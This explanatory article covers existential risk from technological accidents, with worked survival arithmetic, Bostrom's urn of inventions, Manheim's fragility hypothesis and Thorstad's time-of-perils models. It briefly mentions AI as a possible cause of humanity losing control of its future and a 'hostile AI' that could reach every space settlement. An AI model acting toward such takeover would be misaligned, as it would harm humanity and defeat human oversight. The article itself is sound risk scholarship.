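# Catastrophic accidents with ever more powerful technology, and why staying safe for centuries is hard

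## What the argument says and the arithmetic of repeated risk

A technological accident is serious harm that nobody intended, caused by an unexpected result, a fault or an operator's mistake. Nearly all such accidents are local, such as a boiler bursting or a chemical plant leaking into the town beside it. Since the first nuclear weapons, scientists and philosophers have asked whether an accident could be bad enough to end civilization, and whether a species that keeps inventing more powerful tools can avoid such an accident for centuries. They now ask this about particle physics, engineered pathogens and artificial intelligence as well as nuclear weapons.

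The worry rests on a short argument:

1. As technology grows more powerful, the damage that a single error can do grows with it.
2. At some level of power, one error could cause an existential catastrophe: human extinction, or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects.
3. People and machines never stop making errors altogether.
4. Once humanity reaches that level, therefore, it has to avoid the fatal error again and again, without end.

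People who accept these steps often conclude that disaster is only a matter of time, because even a small yearly chance adds up. That conclusion needs an extra assumption, which the arithmetic below makes explicit.

Repetition matters so much because engineers usually make technology safer by learning from accidents, which is not possible with existential risks. As the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in *Existential Risks* (2002), "There is no opportunity to learn from errors", so precautions have to come before the first failure. The philosopher Toby Ord told the interviewer Andy Fitch that this also rules out the ordinary way of measuring a risk. To estimate a one-in-a-hundred chance, an experimenter might run a thousand trials and count the failures. Nobody can do that with existential risks, so estimates have to rest on indirect evidence and judgment.

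### Existential catastrophes, accidents and attacks

Bostrom's definition of existential risk covers any outcome that would annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Because the damage must be permanent, even an accident that killed a billion people would fall outside the definition if the survivors could rebuild. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) uses the looser term "global catastrophic risk" for events that could seriously damage human well-being worldwide, and notes that only some of those would lead to extinction. A catastrophe can also be existential without killing everyone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes between biological survival, the capacities of civilization, and people's meaningful control over their own future, any of which humanity might lose permanently.

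An accident, such as a virus escaping from a laboratory through a torn glove, differs from an attack, such as a terrorist releasing the same virus on purpose, and from a war that a government knowingly chooses. A war also counts as an accident here if a president orders a launch because a faulty sensor reports incoming missiles. The order is deliberate, but it rests on a false belief caused by the fault. Bostrom uses accidental nuclear war as an example of how the distinction blurs. In his account, reactors alone cannot destroy the planet, but military rivalry leads countries to use the same physics in weapons on hair-trigger alert.

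Leaving out malice makes the argument narrower and in one way stronger, since it would hold even if everyone meant well. But it also leaves out much of the danger, because deliberate attacks and wars add to the risk from accidents. Bostrom thought that responsible engineering could make a species-destroying accident with self-replicating nanomachines extremely improbable, and he ranked accidental misuse below malicious misuse.

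### A constant risk, repeated

Suppose that the chance of catastrophe in any one year is r, and that it never changes. The chance of getting through one year is 1 − r. Getting through n years means getting through each in turn, so the chances multiply:

chance of surviving n years = (1 − r)^n

With r at 0.1%, humanity has about a 90% chance of surviving a century and a 37% chance of surviving a millennium. The chance of catastrophe within the millennium is therefore 63%. Adding up the thousand yearly risks would give 100%, which is too high because each year's risk applies only if humanity has survived the years before it.

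The formula can also be used to work out how low the yearly risk must be to make a long future likely. For a 90% chance of lasting 1,000 years, the yearly risk can be no higher than about 1 in 9,500. A yearly risk of 1 in 1,000, which a risk manager might consider acceptable, is more than nine times too high.

If the annual risk is constant, past survival makes a disaster neither more nor less likely. A civilization that has survived a thousand years at a risk of 0.1% a year has the same 90% chance of surviving the next century as it had of surviving the first.

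### Many sources of risk

The yearly figure usually combines the risks from many places where something could go wrong. If a thousand sites each have a one-in-a-million chance a year of causing the catastrophe, the chance that none of them causes it that year is 0.999999 multiplied by itself a thousand times, or about 99.9%. The total risk is therefore about one in a thousand a year. At that rate, the world would have only a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years, even if every site had an excellent safety case.

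Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, generalized this. If E independent actors each have a yearly chance P of ending civilization, the chance of surviving y years is (1 − P)^(E·y). Civilization then lasts less than 1/(E·P) years on average, with a median of about 0.7/(E·P). For the thousand sites, the median is roughly 700 years. To guess how large E might become, Sotos counted scientists with at least five papers on genetic techniques over eight years and found about 180,000. If every one of them could end civilization, each person's yearly chance of doing so would have to stay below about one in 180 million to keep the total risk to one in a thousand a year.

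No known technique gives 180,000 people that power, and Sotos said explicitly that he used the number as a stand-in for a technique nobody has yet described. His P also covers disasters from any cause, "intended or not", so his forecast that civilization would probably last only decades to centuries includes deliberate disasters as well as accidents. The risk from accidents alone also multiplies with the number of actors.

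All this assumes that the sites fail independently. Suppose instead that every failure comes from a single flaw in a shared component, which makes all thousand sites fail at once. Each site still has a one-in-a-million chance of failing in a given year, but the chance that any site fails that year is now also one in a million, a thousand times lower than before. When one failure is enough to end everything, the overall risk is therefore lower if the sites fail together than if they fail independently.

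Dependence between safeguards, however, raises the risk. If two barriers each fail independently once in a thousand trials, both fail together once in a million. If a tenth of each barrier's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as a power cut, both fail together about once in ten thousand trials, a hundred times as often.

Bad years have a similar effect. Imagine that once a decade some upheaval makes each of the thousand sites a hundred times more dangerous for a year. The average yearly risk is then about 1%, ten times the figure an inspector would reach by looking only at quiet years. Ord calls such upheavals risk factors. He told Fitch that ruling out war between great powers would remove perhaps a tenth of the existential risk of the coming century. One catastrophe can also weaken the defence against another. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins point out that after a nuclear war,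 the world might lack the means to deflect an asteroid.

### A risk that changes

No real risk stays constant for a thousand years. To handle a changing one, researchers use the hazard rate, the chance of catastrophe per unit of time given that none has happened yet. Adding up the hazard rate over a period gives the cumulative risk, H, and the formula becomes

chance of surviving the period = exp(−H)

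where exp(−H) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power −H. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, works a small case: a hazard of 0.01 a month for a year adds up to 0.12, which makes the chance of catastrophe within the year about 11%. When the hazard is small and constant, this formula and (1 − r)^n give almost the same answer.

The chance of staying safe for centuries depends on how the hazard changes over time. The table compares four paths, each starting with a 10% risk in the first century.

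| Risk in each century | Chance of surviving 10 centuries | 1,000 centuries | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 10% | 35% | practically zero | zero |
| 10% divided by the number of the century (10%, 5%, 3.3%, ...) | 74% | 47% | zero |
| 10% divided by the square of that number (10%, 2.5%, 1.1%, ...) | 85% | 84% | 84% |
| Halves every century (10%, 5%, 2.5%, ...) | 81% | 81% | 81% |

The risk is never zero in any row. In the row where it halves each century, humanity still has about an 81% chance of never having a disaster, because the later risks shrink so fast that their sum stays small.

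The economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) show in *Existential Risk and Growth* that humanity has some chance of avoiding a man-made catastrophe for ever if and only if cumulative risk over all future time is finite. A hazard that falls in proportion to t^(−κ), where t is time, meets this condition only when κ is greater than 1. Dividing the risk by the number of the century is the borderline case, with κ equal to 1, and it fails because the sum grows without limit, though very slowly.

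If the annual risk of catastrophe never drops below some fixed level above zero, the chance of survival shrinks towards zero as the years pass. The premise that errors never stop is weaker and does not by itself make catastrophe certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that a world that permanently halts technological development while some risk remains will eventually meet catastrophe. But if that risk is one in a billion a year, the average wait is a billion years. For anyone who cares about the next thousand years, the cumulative risk over that period matters more than whether the sum over all time is finite.

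Whether the hazard will fall fast enough is an empirical question, since the arithmetic applies equally to a hazard that rises. Some writers think that humanity is passing through a "time of perils", in which the risk is high for a few centuries and then very low. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that growing wealth could cause such a fall.

Uncertainty about the yearly risk also affects the estimated chance of long-term survival. Suppose there is an even chance that the yearly risk is zero and an even chance that it is 0.2%. The best estimate for next year is 0.1%, as before. But the chance of surviving a millennium is 57%, well above the 37% that a known risk of 0.1% would give, because survival is certain if the risk is zero. Projecting the best estimate forward as if it were a known constant therefore understates the chance of long-term survival.

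### State risk and transition risk

What the n in the formula should count depends on whether the risk is a state risk or a transition risk. State risk accrues for as long as humanity stays at a given level of technology. For example, each year that missiles remain on alert brings further chances of a false alarm. Transition risk, which some writers call step risk, is risk that humanity runs once, when it develops or first tries a technology. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* traces the distinction to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014).

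For state risk, n counts years. For transition risk it counts steps. Twenty dangerous inventions that each carry a 1% chance of catastrophe leave an 82% chance of coming through all twenty, whether they arrive over twenty years or two thousand. Delay therefore affects the two kinds of risk differently. Gan notes that slowing down spreads the same advances over more months, which adds state risk and leaves transition risk as it was. A full pause stops transition risk while it lasts, but state risk goes on accruing. (Gan's model holds the danger of each step fixed for a given stock of safety knowledge; time spent on making the step safer is a separate benefit.)

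One technology can carry both kinds of risk. For a scenario of very fast AI development, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe and assigns half of the cumulative risk to each kind. Both figures are modelling assumptions, and nobody has measured the real split. The EA Forum entry suggests that most man-made risk comes from transitions, but nuclear stockpiles and laboratories that keep dangerous viruses are also man-made, and the danger from both grows over time.

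### The natural rate, for comparison

Natural hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes are state risks, and humanity has a long record of surviving them. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used that record to estimate how high the yearly chance of natural extinction could plausibly be. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly chance were 1 in 14,000, surviving that long would be about a million times less likely than under a negligible rate, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. A weaker standard of evidence, which rejects rates that make survival ten times less likely, puts it below 1 in 87,000. Applying that standard to the two million years of the genus *Homo* gives the figure later writers quote most, below 1 in 870,000 a year.

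At that rate, humanity would have at least a 99.9% chance of surviving a millennium. The 0.1% annual risk in the worked example is 870 times as high.

Humanity's record of survival may make extinction look less likely than it is, because a species that died out early would have left nobody to study its record. This bias is called an observation selection effect. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled several versions of it. In their simplest model, it moved the bounds by less than a factor of two. It became severe only when they assumed that scientific observers could hardly ever arise early, which they thought implausible. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins relay a different caution from the risk researcher Seth Baum, that the estimate ignores how an old hazard might interact with the fragile systems of a modern civilization.

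There is no comparable record for man-made risks, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say their bound does not cover them. By a statistical rule of thumb, after n years without an event, one can be 95% confident only that the yearly rate is below about 3/n. After a safe decade, the yearly risk could therefore still be as high as about 30%, far too high to count on a safe century. A 99% chance of lasting a century requires a yearly risk of about 1 in 10,000, and confirming that from a clean record alone would take some 30,000 years. The nuclear age has lasted 81 years, and its record, taken at face value, rules out only yearly risks above about 3.7%. At that rate, the chance of surviving the next century would be about 2%.

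## The case that growing power leaves less room for error

### Early warnings

In *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955), the mathematician John von Neumann argued that industrial society was running out of room to expand, a safety factor it had relied on for two centuries. Until the early twentieth century, countries had absorbed the strains of new technology by spreading over more territory and joining into larger political units. Von Neumann thought faster machines had mostly let people act over larger areas in the same time, rather than shortening the time things took, because human habits and reaction times set the pace. This expansion could not continue beyond the size of the Earth, and in his view it had nearly reached that limit.

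Besides bombs, he gave the example of changing the climate on purpose. He expected engineers to be able to do this within a few decades, for instance by spreading thin layers of coloured matter over polar ice. He estimated that it would cost about as much as building a railway system. A mistake would affect everyone on Earth.

Von Neumann traced the crisis to technology outgrowing geography and politics, and wrote that it "does not arise from accidental events or human errors". *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) likewise presents him as warning of bad uses that could start in any country. But if a single act can come to affect the whole planet, so can a mistake. He saw no permanent cure, only "a long sequence of small, correct decisions". His timing was poor, since he thought free energy and deliberate control of the climate were possible within decades,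 and neither has arrived. He ended hopefully, noting that humanity had come through similar tests before.

In his book *Our Final Century* (2003), the cosmologist Martin Rees put the odds that present civilization would survive to 2100 at "no better than 50-50". Spread evenly over 97 years, that is a risk of about 0.7% a year. In *A planet on the brink of oblivion*, an article setting out the book's argument, Rees (2003) imagined millions of people with their fingers on the button of a doomsday machine, so that one person's error would be enough to end everything. His odds are a personal judgment. They cover malice as well as "misadventure", and they refer to the end of present civilization, which humanity might outlive, so his estimate for existential accidents alone would have to be lower.

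In *A darker future for our pale blue dot*, a review of the book, the former diplomat Crispin Tickell doubted the odds and put more faith in human ingenuity, "at least once the problems are recognised". That condition is hard to meet if the accident is the first sign of the problem. Rees doubted for a different reason that the world would ever reach the extreme case, in which one person could destroy it alone. He compared that case to a house of cards too tall to build. Long before then, millions of people would be able to cause disasters as bad as the worst terrorist attacks, and society might decay under the repeated shocks.

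More powerful technology could leave no room for error, because nobody can learn from an existential catastrophe, as Bostrom pointed out in 2002. He added that our institutions, norms and fears come from disasters that most people survived, such as epidemics and Chernobyl, and may be poorly suited to a danger nobody has witnessed. Markets are also likely to supply too little protection against such a catastrophe, because everyone benefits from it whether or not they pay.

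Bostrom's argument is that we cannot learn from a fatal error, but we might still learn from smaller failures of the same kind if any happen first. The hardest cases are therefore technologies that produce no small failures before a fatal one.

### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are moderately harmful or bring both benefits and harms. A black ball is a technology that "invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it". Humanity has not drawn one so far, which Bostrom attributes more to luck than to careful policy. No one can put a ball back: "We can invent but we cannot un-invent." Governments can dismantle a weapon, but the knowledge of how to make it remains, and if people forgot it, later researchers would rediscover it.

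Bostrom illustrates this luck with nuclear weapons. An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult and expensive to make. He asks what would have happened if a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass had been enough. The physicist Michael Nielsen points out in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) that nobody could have known in advance that a bomb would take so much effort. The scarcity of the right material, rather than the price of energy, keeps ordinary people from building nuclear weapons. At wholesale prices, the electricity equivalent to a one-kiloton explosion costs roughly $50,000.

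According to the hypothesis, if technology continues to develop, humanity will at some point acquire capabilities that "make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless it leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". The world is in that condition now. States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing highly illegal things, or solve global problems together. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilization even if doing so badly hurt them too.

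"Devastation" here means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Humanity could recover from either, so devastation need not be an existential catastrophe, and the hypothesis could be true even if no technology threatens human survival. Bostrom doesn't claim that the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

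He distinguishes four kinds of vulnerability. Three arise from people's choices: mass destruction becomes easy enough for a few malicious people to cause (Type-1), powerful actors gain an incentive to cause it (Type-2a), or very many people each gain an incentive to do slight damage that adds up (Type-2b). The fourth, Type-0, concerns accidents. It exists if some technology "carries a hidden risk such that the default outcome" of discovering it is "inadvertent civilizational devastation".

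### Bad luck and race pressure

Bostrom calls an unwanted disaster "inadvertent" only if its cause is "bad luck, not coordination failure". This means that the people in charge would have gone ahead even if they had all been cooperating, because they wrongly believed that the benefits outweighed the harms.

Bostrom adds this condition because of a scenario he calls "Castle Bravissimo", after Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954 that was two and a half times as powerful as its designers had calculated. Imagine that a nuclear explosion could set fire to the atmosphere, and that American physicists during the Second World War put the chance at 1% and knew that ten more years of study would settle the matter. They would want to wait, but they would also fear that Germany was building a bomb and that Hitler would not stop for a 1% risk, so they might test anyway. If the atmosphere then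 burned, nobody would have intended it, but the pressure to go first would have been part of the cause. He therefore says that this version fits Type-2a, with a harm that is uncertain.

The pressure to test is strong because the danger that the air will burn is the same whichever country runs the test. If a rival is going to test regardless, one country's restraint does little to protect the world and leaves that country without the weapon. Both sides can reason this way, so the test goes ahead even though each would have preferred that nobody ran it.

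Bostrom's distinction affects which remedies would work. An enforceable treaty could prevent a disaster caused by a race, but not, by itself, a true Type-0 disaster, because cooperating governments would have approved the experiment too. Preventing a Type-0 disaster takes better knowledge or more caution about what nobody yet understands. Bostrom's clearer example of one is a physics experiment that unexpectedly converts the planet into an exotic form of matter. He considers the calculated chance negligible and worries more about a hidden flaw in the calculation.

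It would often be hard to tell whether bad luck or a race caused an accident, since competition also determines how long people study a danger before they act. Suppose a team overlooks a reaction that another year of work would have revealed. The result is a complete surprise to the team, but they would have taken the extra year if they had no rival.

Coordination can fail even without rivalry. Bostrom mentions the "unilateralist's curse", which affects groups whose members share the same goals but judge the evidence differently, because the most optimistic member decides for everyone. If ten well-meaning laboratories each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous experiment is safe, the chance that at least one of them runs it is 65%.

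### The cryptography findings of December 2026

A danger can go unnoticed for a long time in technology that billions of people use. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, the AI companies Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed", so engineers had unknowingly built on them.

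Both companies say the findings are not an immediate threat to the public. NIST, the American standards agency, has newer "post-quantum" standards that rest on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, cautioned that, as far as outsiders know, AI has not "cracked" encryption.

This hidden danger was not a Type-0 vulnerability, because finding the weaknesses did no damage and serious harm would require someone to exploit them deliberately. The companies also had time to respond. They informed the US government and moved the replacement of their own systems forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. There would be no time to respond if the first successful experiment were itself the disaster.

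Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding their methods, but they made their discoveries separately, which suggests that secrecy will not work for long. They did not say whether they had found the same weaknesses. If both found the same ones, a third team probably could too, and if they found different ones, there are probably more to find. The companies note that other countries have laboratories too, and argue that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

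This is what earlier writers expected. Von Neumann thought that attempts to keep military science secret succeeded for perhaps half a decade, and Bostrom calls censorship "at best a stopgap", because others can rediscover the information. Two companies at the same frontier are a weak test, though, because a team without comparable models might need much longer. A short delay also helps a great deal when defenders can switch to something better, as they can here. In Bostrom's story of the easy atomic bomb, defenders would instead have had to do without glass and electricity.

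### Collapse without a deadly invention

Many unrelated services depend on the same few cryptographic methods, so one flaw can weaken all of them. In *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, the risk researcher David Manheim argues that this kind of dependence could bring down civilization even without a "black ball", a single invention that destroys civilization by default. He hypothesizes that if technology keeps developing indefinitely, its systems will become so fragile that a shock big enough to cause complete collapse becomes almost certain. Even if each invention is beneficial on its own, danger can come from the way they accumulate and depend on one another.

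His simplest model is a system that fails if any one of its parts fails. The parts fail independently, so their risks combine in the same way as those of a thousand independent dangerous sites. Manheim compares old and new farms. A family farm once needed a family to run it, a blacksmith and draft animals. If each had a 2% chance of failing in a given year, the farm had about a 6% chance of losing something essential. A modern farm needs satellite positioning, specialized chips, remote servers and much else. With fifty essential inputs that each fail only 0.5% of the time, the chance is about 22%. Every input is four times as reliable as before, and the farm as a whole fails almost four times as often. (These percentages are only an illustration, and real farms have substitutes for some inputs.)

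Manheim worries that failures increasingly strike everyone at once. In the past, a farmer whose crop failed could often borrow from a neighbour. When the 2011 tsunami shut a factory in Japan, carmakers discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from that one plant. They had missed this despite trying to reduce the risks in their supply chains. A shared technique can have the same effect as a shared supplier. The security flaw known as Spectre affected processors from different manufacturers because they all used the same method of predicting which instructions would come next.

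Companies have reasons to fix such problems, but Manheim argues that they will do too little. A firm can lose no more than its own value, while its failure may harm many others, so the level of protection that makes sense for the firm is too low for society. Moderate spending could even increase the danger, because it makes failures rarer without eliminating them, and people use the longer gaps between failures to build larger systems on top of the hidden weakness. By then it is difficult to go back, because firms have scrapped the older equipment and the workers who knew how to use it have left. These cascades closely resemble what the sociologist Charles Perrow called "system accidents", in which several small failures interact in a way nobody foresaw.

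Manheim lists conditions that would refute his hypothesis if they failed:

- Efficiency must continue to win over resilience in at least one critical system, such as agriculture or communications.
- Growth must not make resources so plentiful that spare capacity becomes cheap.
- At least some weaknesses must remain hard to find in advance.

Collapse also requires that people have no simpler system to fall back on, and that failures spread from one system to another or share a cause.

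The evidence supports parts of this mechanism better than it supports the conclusion. Carmakers survived the pigment shortage. An outage at Salesforce, whose customer-tracking software many firms use, only briefly interrupted sales work across several industries. Manheim himself notes that computer networks are robust because engineers designed them to be, so more complex systems need not be more fragile. His claim that collapse is nearly certain also depends on the trend continuing without limit.

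Bostrom's Type-0 accident is a transition risk, in which researchers take one new step and misjudge it. Manheim's cascade comes from fragility, a state risk that grows as people connect more systems, and the final trigger may be something as ordinary as a flood or a faulty server. Fragility gives more warning than a Type-0 accident, since small outages reveal some of the weak points. A physics accident could kill everyone at once, whereas a cascade would leave land, books and probably many survivors, so it would be existential only if they could never rebuild. Manheim adds that better policing would not reduce fragility, for which the remedy is spare capacity and research into more resilient technology. The two dangers could also combine, because an unexpected blow does more harm in a world that has no reserves.

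### Do damage and errors behave as the argument requires?

The first premise is that the worst damage a single error can cause grows with technology. This worst case has become worse, since no single device could destroy a city before 1945. Most inventions do not increase the damage an error can cause. Bostrom says that the risk of accidental devastation is usually negligible, and that it becomes significant mainly when a technology disturbs nature in a new way or creates unprecedented conditions.

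Experts can also misjudge how bad the worst case is. Nielsen gives the example of Admiral William Leahy, the most senior American military officer of the Second World War, who had taught physics and chemistry. Leahy predicted that the atomic bomb would never go off, and said he spoke as an expert in explosives. Nielsen argues that, to someone who doesn't know the new physics, it does seem absurd that two inert lumps of material, each light enough for one person to carry, could destroy a city when brought together quickly.

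But how much damage a technology can do also depends on the world around it. Fire is much less dangerous in a city with fire-resistant buildings, firefighters and safety laws, and whether a new virus causes a pandemic depends partly on people's existing immunity. So the worst case can get better as well as worse. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986. Governments have since dismantled most of them, which leaves fewer that a mistake could set off, although people still know how to build them.

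The danger stops growing if errors become rare fast enough. The hazard rate depends on how often people do something risky, how likely they are to make an error each time, and how likely an error is to be fatal. If people do risky things ten times as often and an error is ten times as likely to be fatal, the chance of an error on each attempt has to fall to a hundredth of what it was just to keep the hazard rate the same.

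Engineers have managed larger improvements than that. Von Neumann reported in 1955 that computers with thousands of vacuum tubes performed many millions of actions a second with only a few errors a day or week, on the order of one error in a hundred billion actions. Engineers could make them this reliable because faulty tubes were common and did little harm, which left plenty of failures to study. The first trial of a new technology has no earlier failures to study, and its greatest danger may be a mistake in the theory, which reliable equipment does not correct. Nobody has a long record of how often experts misjudge entirely new phenomena, so the claim that such errors are not becoming rarer fast enough is much less certain than the claim that the worst case has become worse.

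### Where the urn misleads

In the simple version of the urn, inventors draw balls with no clue to their colour. Bostrom adds three complications. The balls might have textures that hint at their colour, so people could leave the suspicious ones alone. Elastic bands might tie some balls together, so that one invention brings others with it. And many people are drawing at once, in competition. The textures give some reason for hope, but they help least with Type-0 technologies, which show little or no sign of danger beforehand.

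Another problem is with Bostrom's claim that if the urn contains a black ball and research continues, "we will eventually reach it". That would follow if people were certain to empty the urn. But Nielsen thinks most possible technologies will never be discovered, because there are far too many combinations of matter and information to search, so a black ball could stay in the urn for ever.

The colours are not fixed either. If the harm from an invention depends on the defences around it, a ball that would be black in one century might be grey in another. So Nielsen thinks we should ask about whole sets of technologies and the institutions that govern them. Manheim replaces the urn with a robot exploring unknown ground in search of rewards. The robot may fall into a trap, which corresponds to a black ball. It may also dig so carelessly that the ground caves in, which the urn cannot represent.

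None of these corrections makes humanity's good record so far very reassuring. Suppose, in the simplest version of the urn, that people have drawn 10,000 balls and none was black. By the rule of thumb for years without a catastrophe, up to about 3 in 10,000 of the balls could still be black. At that rate, the next 10,000 draws would have a 95% chance of including at least one black ball. Later inventions may also be unlike earlier ones, which would make the record even weaker evidence about future risk.

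Even over billions of years, random processes have tried only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter. Scientists search in particular directions, guided by what they understand, and can reach arrangements that nature never produced. People sometimes argue that if an easy way to destroy the world existed, chance would already have produced it, but for these reasons Nielsen finds the argument reasonable only up to a point.

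Nielsen imagines a planet where a catastrophic fire is possible and nobody suspects it. Its air is carbon dioxide, which puts out ordinary fires, and its sand is made of magnesium grains with a thin inert coating. The inhabitants have never seen a fire. If one of their chemists produced a little oxygen and a strong spark, the magnesium could ignite and draw more oxygen from the carbon dioxide, and the fire would spread across the sand. Nielsen has not done the detailed calculations, but if the chemistry works, a chemist who made that spark without understanding it would cause a Type-0 disaster after a long history of apparently safe experiments.

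Nielsen contrasts Bostrom's hypothesis with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", according to which it is extremely unlikely that any set of capabilities will make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even under the present world order. He sees a range of positions between the two, and no ordinary test that could decide among them, since both hypotheses concern every technology people might ever develop. People's views therefore depend heavily on their training. In his experience, physicists, chemists and biologists who know the history of their fields have learned to expect surprises from nature, while people from other fields often have a much weaker sense of how much may remain undiscovered.

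## The case that the danger is temporary

Even if technology has made the world dangerous, the danger might pass. In *Pale Blue Dot*, the astronomer Carl Sagan (1994) imagined many planets on which intelligent life discovers the laws of nature and soon gains the power to save or take lives on a scale never before possible. Some civilizations set limits on what anyone may do and survive what he called the "time of perils", while less fortunate or less careful ones die out.

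The philosopher Derek Parfit thought that humanity was living through its "most dangerous and decisive period". He believed that if people acted wisely for the next few centuries, humanity would survive this period and its descendants could spread through the galaxy. William MacAskill notes in *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?* (2020) that Parfit asserted this in his books without arguing for it. Toby Ord has since defended a similar view at length in *The Precipice* (2020). He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, and he blames a lack of wisdom more than an excess of technology.

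The time of perils hypothesis holds that existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. Evidence that the risk is high now is not evidence that it will fall. If it stays high, humanity probably won't survive for long, and if it keeps rising, the most dangerous period is still ahead.

### How short the danger must be, and how low the later risk

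The philosopher David Thorstad worked out what the hypothesis requires in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022) and again in *High risk, low reward*. He starts with a Simple Model, which he takes from Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Every century that humanity survives has the same value, v. The chance of extinction in each century is always r, and nothing of value follows extinction. The expected value of the future, V, is then the value of each century multiplied by the chance of surviving it, added up over all centuries:

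V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + ... = v(1 − r)/r

If v is 1, V is the expected number of centuries ahead. V is 4 if the risk is 20% a century, which is close to Ord's estimate, and 999 if the risk is 0.1%.

In this model, halving this century's risk adds half a century to the expected future, whether the risk is high or low. Surviving this century secures the century itself and everything expected after it, which together come to 1/r centuries. Halving a 20% risk makes survival ten percentage points more likely, and survival is worth five centuries, so the gain is half a century. Halving a 2% risk adds only one percentage point, but survival is now worth fifty centuries, so the gain is again half a century. When the risk is higher, halving it raises the chance of survival more, but the future it protects is expected to be shorter, and the two effects cancel out.

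Thorstad shows that pessimism about risk still limits the value of reducing it under more generous assumptions. Suppose the Nth century is worth N² times as much as this one. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 50,000 times as much as this century if the risk is 0.2% per century, but only 4.5 times as much if it is 20%. In the Simple Model, cutting the risk by a tenth in every future century, starting from 20%, is worth just over half as much as this century.

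Thorstad then lets the danger end. In his time-of-perils model, the risk stays at r for N centuries and afterwards drops to a lower level, s, for ever:

V = [1 − (1 − r)^N] × v(1 − r)/r + (1 − r)^N × v(1 − s)/s

Nearly all the expected value comes from the second part of the formula, which is the chance of getting through the perilous period multiplied by the value of the safer future. The table applies the formula to a perilous period with a 20% risk in each century.

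| Length of the perilous period | Chance of getting through | Expected future if the later risk is 1% a century | If it is 0.1% | If it is 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 64% | 65 centuries | 641 | 6,401 |
| 5 centuries | 33% | 35 centuries | 330 | 3,279 |
| 10 centuries | 11% | 14 centuries | 111 | 1,077 |
| 20 centuries | 1.2% | 5 centuries | 15 | 119 |
| 50 centuries | 0.001% | 4 centuries | 4 | 4 |

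If the risk is 20% a century for five centuries, humanity has a 33% chance of surviving them. If the risk then falls to 1% a century, the survivors can expect only about a hundred more centuries. Because humanity may not survive the first five, its expected future today is about 35 centuries. The later risk has to be far lower than 1% for humanity to expect a future of thousands of centuries. Even that does not help if the perilous period lasts fifty centuries, because almost no civilization would survive it.

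Thorstad compares this situation to that of a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. Great effort to survive makes sense if the danger lasts a weekend, but if it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die whatever they do.

Humanity's chance of surviving the next thousand years depends more on how long the perilous period lasts than on the risk that remains afterwards. If five perilous centuries are followed by five with a 1% risk each, that chance is 31%. Removing the later risk would raise it only to 33%, but if the danger lasted all ten centuries, it would be 11%.

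Thorstad's later paper, *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), criticizes calculations that hide how far the risk has to fall. Bostrom had estimated the value of a seemingly tiny reduction in the total chance of existential catastrophe, one in a hundred million. But for humanity to have even a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of lasting another billion years, the risk must average less than two in a million per century, about a hundred thousand times lower than 20%.

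The same paper warns against ignoring background risk, meaning all the dangers that a particular measure leaves in place. Thorstad reworked a published estimate for a $250 billion programme that would reduce the existential risk from pathogens by 1%. On the estimate's most alarming assumption about pathogens, the programme would cost about 12 cents for each year of human life it saved. Once he included a total risk of 20% a century, the cost rose to about $50. Even abolishing the pathogen risk would not achieve much by itself. If it makes up two of the 20 percentage points, removing it for ever lengthens the expected future from 4 centuries to about 4.6. (The third mistake, neglecting how population might change, affects how much the future is worth rather than how long it lasts.)

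Any way out of the time of perils therefore has to work soon and against nearly every serious danger. Thorstad doubts that one exists. Pessimists think the risk is high because new technology is so destructive. Future technology will be more powerful still, so by their own reasoning the risk is likely to rise. They need to identify something that would reverse the trend. The candidates are growing wealth, settlements in space, an end to dangerous discoveries, better institutions and advanced AI.

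### Settlements in space

Sagan thought that every long-lived civilization must eventually choose "spaceflight or extinction", because asteroids and comets keep striking inhabited planets. He expected that, given a good enough reason, a fair number of people could be living on or inside asteroids by the twenty-second century.

Spreading humanity across several self-sufficient settlements would make extinction less likely, because a disaster that destroyed one might spare the others. If each of ten settlements had an independent 10% chance of dying out in a given century, the chance that all ten did so would be one in ten billion. But if there is also a 1% chance of a disaster that destroys every settlement, the total risk of extinction cannot be lower than 1%, however many settlements there are.

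For this reason, Ord doubts that settling space would be enough. He thinks disease, war and tyranny would be somewhat likely to spread from one planet to others, and that a hostile AI or vacuum collapse would probably reach them all. Vacuum collapse is a hypothetical physics accident in which empty space changes to a more stable state and destroys everything as the change spreads.

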